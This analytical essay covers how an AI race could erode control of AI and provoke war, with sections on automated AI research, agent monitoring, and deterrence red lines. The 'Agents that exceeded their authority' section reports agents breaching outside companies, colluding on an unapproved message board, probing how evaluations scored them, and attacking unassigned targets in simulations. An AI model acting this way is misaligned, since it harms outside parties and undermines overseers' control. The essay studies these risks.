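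Competition matters most to the last of these choices. If progress is ten times faster than today, a developer that pauses for one month gives a rival with the same speed-up the equivalent of ten months of progress at today's pace, while a developer with no rival loses only a month. A developer with no rival might still start a recursion, for profit or in the hope of new medicines, and might still misjudge a step. But it could stop after every generation without falling behind, which a developer in a close race could not.

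AI systems have already taken over some of the checking. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported Anthropic's figures for August 2026, when about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and marks about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the second system marks one or two records in every thousand, so people see roughly one record in every one to two million.

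This may be adequate oversight, because nobody could read everything and the 50 are the cases that the monitors rank as most serious. But it works only if the monitors detect serious cases, and none of these figures measures how many they miss.

### What the recursion example assumes

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI, each working at 100 times human speed. In theory, that equals a million researchers, but the argument needs only a tenfold speed-up overall. That leaves plenty of room for wasted effort, which the example has to allow for.

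The number of copies is the least doubtful part of the example. Anthropic's 30,000 agents were already three times as many, but nobody claims they did the work of three million researchers. They fell short because people still had to direct them. A recursion needs AI that can also choose the problems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mentions a possible lack of research "taste" as one reason human labour could remain a bottleneck.

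Computing power could be another bottleneck. Running the copies, testing their ideas and training each new model all require chips. A training run may take weeks, however many researchers are waiting for the result. If part of the work cannot go faster, it soon limits the pace of the whole, a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The table shows the overall speed-up when AI does the rest of the work 100 times faster.

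| Share of research time that AI cannot shorten | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 30% | 3.3 times |
| 10% | 9 times |
| 5% | 17 times |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to take over tasks that now account for about 91% of the working time. Adding more copies of the AI would barely help. If experiments took up 30% of the time and could not be sped up, even an unlimited number of AI researchers that worked instantly could not raise the pace beyond 3.3 times the current one.

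In an example of Amdahl's law, human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A developer can't simply choose to end a chip shortage that slows its research, but it can remove this constraint by reviewing less or letting AI do the reviewing. Human review is also a safeguard, and a developer with a close rival has a strong reason to get rid of it.

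Finally, the example assumes that progress doesn't quickly level off, but improvements may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback must be to overcome this. They call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if it keeps speeding up even without more human researchers or computing power.

Their baseline model follows algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less training compute. By one measure it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Higher efficiency affects the discovery of further improvements in two ways. It changes how hard they are to find, and it produces more capable AI, which helps to look for them. Each effect has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Let a be the direct effect of efficiency on the rate of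 improvement, c the effect of efficiency on AI capability, and b the effect of capability on the rate of improvement. Progress accelerates by itself if:

a + (b × c) > 1

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.4, b is 1 and c is 0.5. The sum is 0.9, so progress slows over time unless people add more researchers or chips. If AI becomes more useful to research and b rises to 1.4, the sum is 1.1 and progress speeds up. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that a alone is well below 1, so steady progress has needed ever more research effort. In this model, even fully automated research could slow down if a shortage of experiments kept b low or new ideas became much harder to find. An intelligence explosion is therefore not guaranteed, whereas the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring one.

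Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents were launched. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain and 15% to a fourfold one. By their estimate, the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, but they call the calculation rough and see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising.

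They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI might become excellent at improving AI, or only at tests of that skill, without improving as fast at other work. Such a system would have less power outside the laboratory than a broadly capable one, but its developers might still lose their understanding of how it works.

Overseers could fall behind long before AI progress reaches the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, because doubling the pace of progress halves the time for each check. Even a temporary burst could lead to a loss of control if a faulty system appeared during it.

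### How far automated AI research has come

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, measures how much of the company's own research AI carries out. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic judged from Slack messages and other internal records that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It found no area where Claude worked at AL5.

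The index is a prototype with no agreed method, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to assess AI's work. The 26% figure could easily be fairly inaccurate. The increase from under 1% is harder to attribute to measurement error, unless staff began to describe or record their work differently during those six months.

Using AI for more of the work does not by itself make progress faster. In September Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration. In November METR estimated, based on 11 weeks with the company's internal data, that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration in well-specified tasks were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

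Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained that METR's figure is higher partly because it included newer models that Anthropic has not released. Infobae also reported METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which METR considers very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

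METR's estimate may also be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and because progress between 2023 and 2025, the comparison period, may have been unusually slow. The estimate does not contradict the one by Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues. They ask whether progress would accelerate if computing power were held constant. METR did not hold it constant, and ruled out only that a faster increase in training compute had caused the change.

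Whether the acceleration continues depends largely on bottlenecks. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident of this conclusion. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine the part that matters most for a forecast. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of the year. The last tasks to automate may well be the hardest, and a trend based on easier ones could miss that. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far, though it allows that shortages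 of energy and chips could cause one.

It also matters for control whether a developer knows how much AI is speeding up its research. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's earlier risk report criticised the company for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it. Anthropic published another risk report in August, and METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If so, the public learned of it more than three months later, from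 an outside reviewer, and a warning threshold is of little use to overseers who find out only after the developer has passed it.

### Gradual dependence on automated decisions

People could also lose control of AI without an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an economy in which AI first writes emails and does paperwork, then runs projects, then supervises departments and supply chains. Each step saves time or money, and a company that refuses to take it loses business to those that do. Eventually the people who could do the work have left or lost their skills, and events move too fast for anyone to follow. People could still switch the systems off, but they would lose their livelihoods if they did.

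People can depend on a system and still control it, as they do with the power grid, even though shutting it down would be ruinous. AI would be different because it would be making decisions, perhaps including decisions about how much to rely on AI. How much control people had left would also depend on how serious the problem was. A government might accept an economic collapse to stop a system that threatened the country's survival, but probably not to correct one that was quietly making bad decisions.

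Competition, most of it ordinary commercial competition, speeds up this process at every step. If every laboratory stopped work on more capable models tomorrow, companies could keep handing decisions to existing ones. Companies without rivals would still automate to save money, but they could more easily afford to keep trained staff in reserve because no competitor could undercut them by cutting that expense. Threatening to sabotage a superintelligence project would do almost nothing to reduce companies' dependence on AI, except by delaying the more capable systems that would deepen it.

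Armed forces are a partial exception, because for them the rivalry between states and the pressure to automate are much the same thing. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare. They worry that a weaker state losing ground might even automate nuclear launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Several governments have given assurances about this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would refrain from automating these decisions.

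AI companies show how quickly reliance on AI can grow. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Code is only part of research, and Anthropic says its most senior people spend their time deciding which problems are worth working on. The reliance was also not irreversible, at least at OpenAI, whose pauses that summer showed that a leading developer could still stop some of its work.

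### Agents that exceeded their authority

The best-documented failure of control so far occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

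The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably been responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after the disclosure. It then moved to contain them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied similar behaviour in 122 runs of a simulation that put no real system at risk. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the company's filters against hacking switched off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of its runs, although nobody had asked it to. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of its runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In a simulation, testers can repeat the same situation and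 count how often something happens, which they cannot do with a real breach. The results do not show how often the public version of Astra would attack targets outside its assignment, because that version has its filters on. Two models are also too few to establish a trend, but the more capable one stayed within its limits less often in this comparison.

In another case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. Whatever the files contained, a government that learns that a foreign company's software has opened them has to decide whether the access was an accident or espionage. Australia is an ally of the United States, but a rival might not have accepted that it was an accident.

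In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour and promised to publish more regularly (The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*).

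These events show that developers can fail to control systems far below superintelligence, and that the failures can affect outsiders, including a foreign government. They fall well short of a full loss of control, because people did contain the agents. Several also arose from faulty tests. An agent told to hack in a test environment that its developer failed to seal off may attack a real company even if it has no tendency to escape human control. The Hugging Face case is more worrying because the agents worked together through a channel that nobody had approved.

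The breaches alone are not enough to show that the race was responsible for badly built tests. Investigators would also need evidence that a developer had dropped or shortened a check to save time, or that developers under less pressure had fewer failures of this kind. A company without rivals would still want to know how well its agents could hack, and would sometimes isolate them badly. Competition probably makes such failures more likely, since a company with more time could repair its test environment before putting a more capable model into it, but the size of this effect is unknown.

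### Whether such failures are ordinary faults

A sceptic could call this normal engineering. New software has faults, developers find and fix them, and the product gets safer. The breaches of 2026 led to investigations, public reports and pauses, all before any AI could do irreparable harm. On this view, an industry that learns from small accidents doesn't need foreign threats to make it careful. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued in the debate that September that companies would pace AI safely on their own.

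Developers have learned a good deal from small accidents, and a world with no visible failures would not necessarily be safer. But such accidents help only if somebody notices the fault in time, people are still able to repair the damage, and the repair still works on the next model. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI had another incident in September, despite having paused some of its training in August.

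Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that trial and error would work in a recursion. Developers would have to get it right the first time, because they could not return to a safer version after losing control. This argument is strongest if the recursion is very fast, and weaker for the twofold acceleration that METR estimates, which still leaves time to find and correct faults.

Faster AI research would leave engineers less time to repair a failure before the models change. If engineers need two months to understand and repair a failure, the models will not have changed much by the time they finish at today's pace. If research were ten times faster, the developer would make what is now 20 months' worth of progress in those two months, and the repair might no longer fit the system it was meant for. The developer could avoid this by pausing its research until the repair was finished, but a rival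 that kept going would gain those 20 months of progress.

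## How fear of a rival's lead could cause a war

A developer that stops to repair a fault may fall behind a rival. Its government can then speed up the project or use force against the rival's. Force looks like a poor choice, because a war would harm both sides, and they could avoid that harm by agreeing beforehand to the terms the war would have produced. The race could cause a war only if something prevents them from making such a deal.

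### Why a promise of restraint is not enough

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why governments that understand the costs of war may still fail to reach an agreement that avoids it. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both now but one would gain by breaking it later, and no authority could enforce it. He regards preventive war as a commitment problem. A rising state cannot guarantee that it won't use its future strength, so a declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

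Suppose that two states are dividing something worth 1 a year. Both value each year's benefit at 90% of the previous year's, so having all of it forever is worth 10. This year each state has an even chance of winning a war, but from next year one of them, the rising state, would have an 80% chance. The winner would take everything for good, and fighting would reduce the declining state's payoff by 1. If the declining state fights this year, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits, the rising state can offer it next year only as much as it could then expect from a war, which is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, or 0.9 at today's value. Even if the rising state let it have all of this year's benefit, waiting would be worth only 1.9, so the declining state attacks.

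A permanent equal split would have been worth 5 to each state, more than either could expect from the war. The rising state could sincerely offer that split today, but both states know that next year it could demand 90% and get it.

In general, the declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war this year, p₂ is its chance from next year on, c is the cost of war to the declining state, and δ is the value of next year's benefit relative to this year's. The formula assumes that the declining state would still fight next year if the offer were bad enough. In the example, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.01.

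The risk of war depends heavily on the speed of the shift. If the rising state's chance of winning increased only from 50% to 55%, waiting could be worth 4.15 to the other state, slightly more than fighting. Concessions can make up for a slow decline but not a sudden one, so an intelligence recursion would be more dangerous in this respect than the same progress spread over decades.

In Fearon's account, the two states understand each other's motives perfectly, and the declining state need not expect an invasion. It "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. One of his examples is Germany in 1914. German leaders feared that as Russia grew stronger, it would press harder in the Balkans, where its interests conflicted with those of Austria, Germany's ally. Russia could not have credibly promised to hold back. But Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself.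 It probably made German leaders more willing to take risks in a crisis that had other causes.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies both of Fearon's reasons to AI and argues that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China does expect this, an American promise of fair treatment would do little to reassure it, because nobody could enforce the promise afterwards.

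Even a sincere promise from Washington never to dominate China would not remove the fear of an accident, because Washington cannot promise to keep control of a system that nobody yet knows how to control. To remove that fear, a deal would have to restrict the project itself.

One way to avoid war, according to Fearon, is for the rising state to give away part of its new strength so that its rival has less reason to attack. European powers once did something similar when a state that gained territory let others take "compensation". Sharing advanced AI with a rival might have the same effect, although a government that had spent heavily to get ahead would be reluctant to share it.

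### When an attack would seem worthwhile

A government considering an attack on a rival's project has to weigh the harm it might prevent against the harm it might suffer. As a rough rule, it attacks if

p × L × s > R

where p is the chance, in its own estimation, that the project will end in the rival's domination or in a disaster. L is the loss it would then suffer, s is the chance that an attack would stop the project, and R is the expected cost of retaliation, including any wider war.

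If L is 100 and the government puts p at 30% and s at 50%, an attack would prevent an expected loss of 15. If the rival has no nuclear weapons, the government might put the expected loss from retaliation at 5, and it would attack. If the rival has nuclear weapons, the government might also see a 20% chance of a nuclear reply that would cause a loss of 90. This adds 18 to the expected loss from retaliation, bringing it to 23, and the government would hold back. The table shows how strongly the government would have to believe in the danger before it attacked.

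| Rival | Chance that an attack works | Expected cost of retaliation | Belief needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons | 50% | 5 | Above 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 50% | 23 | Above 46% |
| Nuclear weapons, project hard to stop | 20% | 23 | Not even certainty is enough |

In the last case, an attack could prevent a loss of at most 20, which is less than the expected loss from retaliation. This case may well be closest to the American and Chinese positions. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attack that only delayed the project would prevent even less of the loss, since the danger would return.

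The results also depend on how bad the feared outcome is. A government that thought a loss of control would mean human extinction might set L at 500. If an attack had a 50% chance of working, a belief of just over 9% would then justify attacking a nuclear power. But a government that feared extinction would have as much reason to stop its own project as to attack its rival's.

The rule uses the government's own estimate of the danger rather than the true danger. A project with a 1% chance of producing superintelligence could still provoke an attack if a rival thought the chance was 50%. The pursuit of superintelligence can therefore be destabilising even if it never succeeds. A foreign government can come to believe that a project is about to succeed because of enormous data centres, boasts by political leaders or optimistic forecasts by company executives.

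In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more to stability than how fast the technology is advancing. He lists four things that enthusiasts expect AGI to give a state: irresistible military and cyber power, protection against attack, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate other countries' politics. Believing in any one of these is enough to make a government feel threatened.

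Because the risk of war depends on what leaders believe, disbelief can also prevent one. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would leave them poorly prepared for a loss of control but less tempted to attack. The newsletter Import AI points out that government advisers who convince leaders that AI will transform the balance of power may also convince them that a rival's project is worth attacking.

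### Attacks that governments considered

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes in countries without nuclear weapons, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981. During the Cold War, people in the West discussed using force to stop the Soviet Union and China from getting the bomb, but no attack followed.

After 1945 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, proposed that the United States use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted to press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, and threaten war if it refused. He expected the Soviet Union to give way. In a 1959 BBC interview he confirmed that he had been willing to consider a preventive war and said he did not repent of it.

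His reasoning follows the decision rule closely. The Soviet Union could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, and he thought a later war between two nuclear powers would be far worse. But the Soviet army was huge and within reach of western Europe, while the American stock of atomic bombs was small, so R was high and s was doubtful even without a Soviet bomb. American officials also expected their nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and a year later President Truman publicly rejected preventive war as a weapon of dictators.

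The United States came closer to attacking China's nuclear programme. In 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help to stop the programme or at least tolerate American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study the following year concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify great political damage or military risks. American intelligence might have missed some sites, and China could rebuild those that an attack destroyed. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China carried out its first test a month later.

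These cases show that a government can fear a rival's weapon for years without attacking. They are less reassuring about superintelligence, because American officials expected to remain much stronger than China even after it had the bomb. If those officials had believed that the first Chinese test would let Beijing disarm the United States, the same study might have recommended an attack.

### Whether the leader or the laggard would attack

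In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether states would go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to others. They treat this as a political question and assume that rapid progress continues. They set out the conditions that strengthen or weaken pressure for a preventive war and apply them to three scenarios. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

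The decision rule suggests why. A laggard has to act on a forecast, because the technology it fears does not yet exist. A state that already has AGI knows it works, so it has less doubt about what a rival's version could do. It may also think its AI would make an attack more likely to succeed and help defend against retaliation. If it put s at 80% and R at 10, a belief of just over 12.5% would justify attacking even a nuclear-armed rival.

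If Burdette and Demelash are right, the laggard could be in the most danger just after it loses the race. A laggard that foresaw this would have another reason to act early. A threat meant to stop the leader from finishing would also address only part of the danger, because somebody would still have to deter the winner from attacking those behind it.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States or China would attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop what looks like harmless activity. They think this could change if a government feared that its rival would gain a decisive advantage, especially once an intelligence explosion was plainly under way. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles that had harmed nobody.

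Recent American statements describe Chinese AI as something to beat, but none of those that Rendall and colleagues quote threatens force. In September 2026 President Trump promised that the United States would stay ahead of China. A month earlier Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote about the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth suggests that Beijing, while slightly behind, believes it would lose if it eased off, but he is an American commentator judging Beijing's motives from outside. Beijing is reportedly suspicious of American calls for a slowdown, but that falls far short of a willingness to attack.

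Russia has already reacted to the fear that American technology might neutralise its nuclear weapons. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that worry about American missile defence seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defences could not stop. Beijing or Washington might likewise build new weapons if it thought a rival's AI endangered its deterrent, which would be expensive and risky but much better than a war.

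### How a crisis could turn into a war

The decision rule describes a government that chooses to attack, but a war could also begin in a crisis that escalates further than either side intended. Kluth recalls Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can credibly threaten to light one, since both would burn, but each can behave in ways that make an accident more likely.

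Rendall and colleagues expect a race to bring more automated warfare, which could make such accidents more likely by leaving less time to think. Systems well short of superintelligence might miss things that people grasp intuitively. Rendall and colleagues mention the strategist Kenneth Payne's view that an AI programmed to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An adversary might also trick these systems. But AI might reason more calmly than a frightened general. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon, although the fear that it could has come up at the United Nations, in the US Congress and at US–China summits.

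Faster weapons can also increase the advantage of striking first. Fearon shows that a large enough advantage leaves no division of the stakes that both sides would respect. Suppose that A would win 70% of the time if it struck first but only 40% if B did, and that war would cost each side a tenth of the stakes. A would need at least 60% of the stakes to prefer peace to a surprise attack, and B would need at least 50%, which adds up to 110%. If war cost each side a fifth of the stakes, they would need only 90% in total, so a peaceful division would be possible.

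Fearon doubts that leaders often see their situation so starkly, and finds no sign that they did even in July 1914. He thinks it more likely that a first-strike advantage leaves fewer deals that both sides would accept, which makes other quarrels harder to settle. AI could have this effect if leaders came to believe that a sudden cyberattack would blind their opponent, whether or not it would.

Disagreement about who is ahead adds to the risk of war. Governments can count missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to measure and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Both sides could therefore think they would probably win.

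In Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, Russian leaders thought that Japan would not dare to attack, but Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its untested army had improved. Japan might have won concessions by convincing Russia of its strength. But Russia had no reason to believe an announcement alone, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. A government with a secret AI capability could face the same choice. If it proved that it could disable a rival's defences, the rival might repair them, and if it kept the capability secret, the rival might underestimate it and refuse to compromise.

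### Taiwan

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

Fearon's 1995 paper points out that some territory is itself a source of military power, so ceding it strengthens the other side in every later dispute. His example is Finland, which refused in 1939 to cede a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Finnish leaders did not trust him to stop there, and the result was a war that both sides wanted to avoid. In theory, this problem can cause a war only if even the smallest concession would shift the balance of power sharply. Most territory can be ceded a little at a time, but the handful of factories that make most of the best chips would be hard to hand over in small parts.

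An invader that captured the factories might be unable to run them without foreign suppliers and skilled staff. Even so, a war that stopped production might set American AI companies back more than Chinese ones, because American export controls already limit what China can buy. If Beijing believed that the United States was close to superintelligence, it might see this difference as a reason to act sooner. But it would also have to consider possible American military intervention and the harm to its own economy.

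A war over Taiwan could also spread to AI projects elsewhere. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects either side might attack the other's AI sector to weaken it or to force concessions, even if AI played no part in starting the war. Fearon adds that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack. But he thinks AI would on the whole favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground or water. Fear of a rival's AI would matter here mainly by making governments bolder in a quarrel they already have, as German fear of Russia did in 1914.

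### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Much of the fear of a rival's lead rests on the idea that superintelligence could neutralise nuclear weapons. In his paper for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that this is very unlikely. To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need either to destroy all of its opponent's weapons in one strike or to build an almost perfect defence. The strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at nearly the same time, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys and make random choices, which even a superintelligence could not predict without the information that determines them. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop weapons delivered in other ways.

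Wealth and superior weapons are of limited use for conquering a state that can still destroy some of the attacker's cities. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. If he is right, L is lower, because a nuclear-armed laggard need not fear conquest, and R stays high for anyone who attacks a nuclear power.

The argument is strong, but it deals only with domination. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own, so his argument would do little to reassure a government that feared losing control of AI. He also accepts that AI could weaken existing deterrents for a time, and that states' efforts to restore them could be dangerous.

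Rendall and colleagues reply that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis. Fearon partly agrees. He considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about two sides that each fear the other will strike. But a government that wrongly believes it will lose its deterrent next year still faces its rival's nuclear weapons today. It is more likely to build new weapons or put its forces on higher alert than to launch a war, though higher alert would itself make an accident more likely.

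### Whether faster progress could keep the peace

In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in the long period before AGI, when governments can only guess what their rivals have and what they intend. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty led to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union. She thinks this period would be shorter if AI advanced quickly and governments could see each other's progress. AGI might then help prevent wars by predicting how a rival would respond to sanctions or a blockade. Rivals that ran similar simulations might at least agree about what would happen if they fought.

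Kreps's case depends on enough openness for governments to follow test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. She admits that a state might gain by hiding its work while its rival revealed its own. The collection's editors contrast her paper with one by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who thinks that haste itself causes accidents and crises. The editors suggest that competition might make openness less likely.

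Openness can correct a mistaken fear, but in Fearon's example of preventive war, each state knows the other's strength exactly and they still fight, because the balance of power is about to shift too quickly for a deal to hold. Faster progress would therefore help only if what governments saw reassured them. If they saw that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, they would have less time to respond and a better reason to attack.

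### Whether espionage would erode a lead

Some analysts think that a lead in AI would not last long enough to be worth a war, because rivals would steal the technology. Brundage says the leading companies are far from ready to stop a capable state from stealing it. Mueller thinks China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, and then to copy what it could and put the technology to better use. An attack would disrupt the research that China hoped to copy. In Fearon's model, theft would have much the same effect as voluntary compensation, since the declining state would gain part of its rival's new strength.

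Stealing a model does not provide the chips needed to run it on a large scale, as Brundage acknowledges. If AI were rapidly improving itself, a stolen model might also be out of date within weeks. A government might not know whether its spies had obtained the latest version, so it could fear a rival's lead that had already disappeared.

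## Which stage of AI development a threat could be tied to

A government that fears a rival's AI project but does not want a war has to tell the rival its red line in advance, meaning the act or condition that it says will bring a response. "Do not build superintelligence" is too vague to be a red line, because the violation could be announcing the aim, buying the chips, automating the research or finishing the system. Several years could pass between the announcement and the finished system.

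*Refining MAIM* (2025) is an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. It sets three tests for a red line: a rival must be unable to do what the line is meant to prevent without crossing it, the other side must be able to see the crossing, and both must know where the line is. A line that easily passes one test may fail another. If the line is superintelligence itself, a rival can't build it without crossing the line, but outsiders might not find out in time. A huge data centre is much easier to see, but a rival with better methods might reach superintelligence without one.

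### What MAIM already forbids

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is already a threat against some ways of pursuing superintelligence, not just against having it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes MAIM, says rivals will sabotage any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", and describes their targets as "destabilizing AI projects". A state can make such a bid or run such a project years before it has superintelligence.

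Neither phrase makes clear when pursuit becomes forbidden. A bid is partly a matter of intention, which satellite images cannot show. "Unilateral" suggests that a project shared with other countries would be acceptable, but leaves unclear how much its owner would have to share. "Destabilizing" describes an effect on others, so an unchanged project could become forbidden because a rival had grown more nervous. A suspicious government could call Meta's superintelligence laboratory or Alibaba's investment plan a bid for dominance, while the companies would say they were developing products.

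The proposal is more definite about an intelligence recursion. Its appendix lists fully autonomous AI research as a "critical capability", along with highly sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology. Abecassis quotes a later post on X in which Hendrycks gives thousands of AIs doing fully automated research as an example of a red line. Hendrycks also says there that such a recursion would probably take months and be visible enough to sabotage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states would clearly be justified in disrupting an intelligence recursion.

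They do not claim that recursion should be the only line, and they want governments to clarify and revise their lines in talks. They also expect the threat to affect how a rival works even if the rival refuses to stop. If only a recursion would trigger sabotage, a state determined to build superintelligence has a reason to choose a slower method that keeps people in charge. That would make a loss of control less likely, but it would do less to prevent dominance, since a state could still pull well ahead using the slower method.

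Where the line lies also affects whether other countries would see the threat as legitimate. RAND's Iskander Rehman and his colleagues called threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe an attempt at total dominance, and that threatening sabotage is self-defence. They admit that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expect this to change as its dangers become clearer. Their reply is persuasive if a project is an attempt at total dominance, but it would not justify sabotaging a company that had only bought a large number of chips.

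### Six possible lines

The table lists six stages that a state could tie a threat to, roughly from earliest to latest. The order is not strict, because a model might show dangerous hacking skills long before anyone started a recursion.

| Line | What it forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
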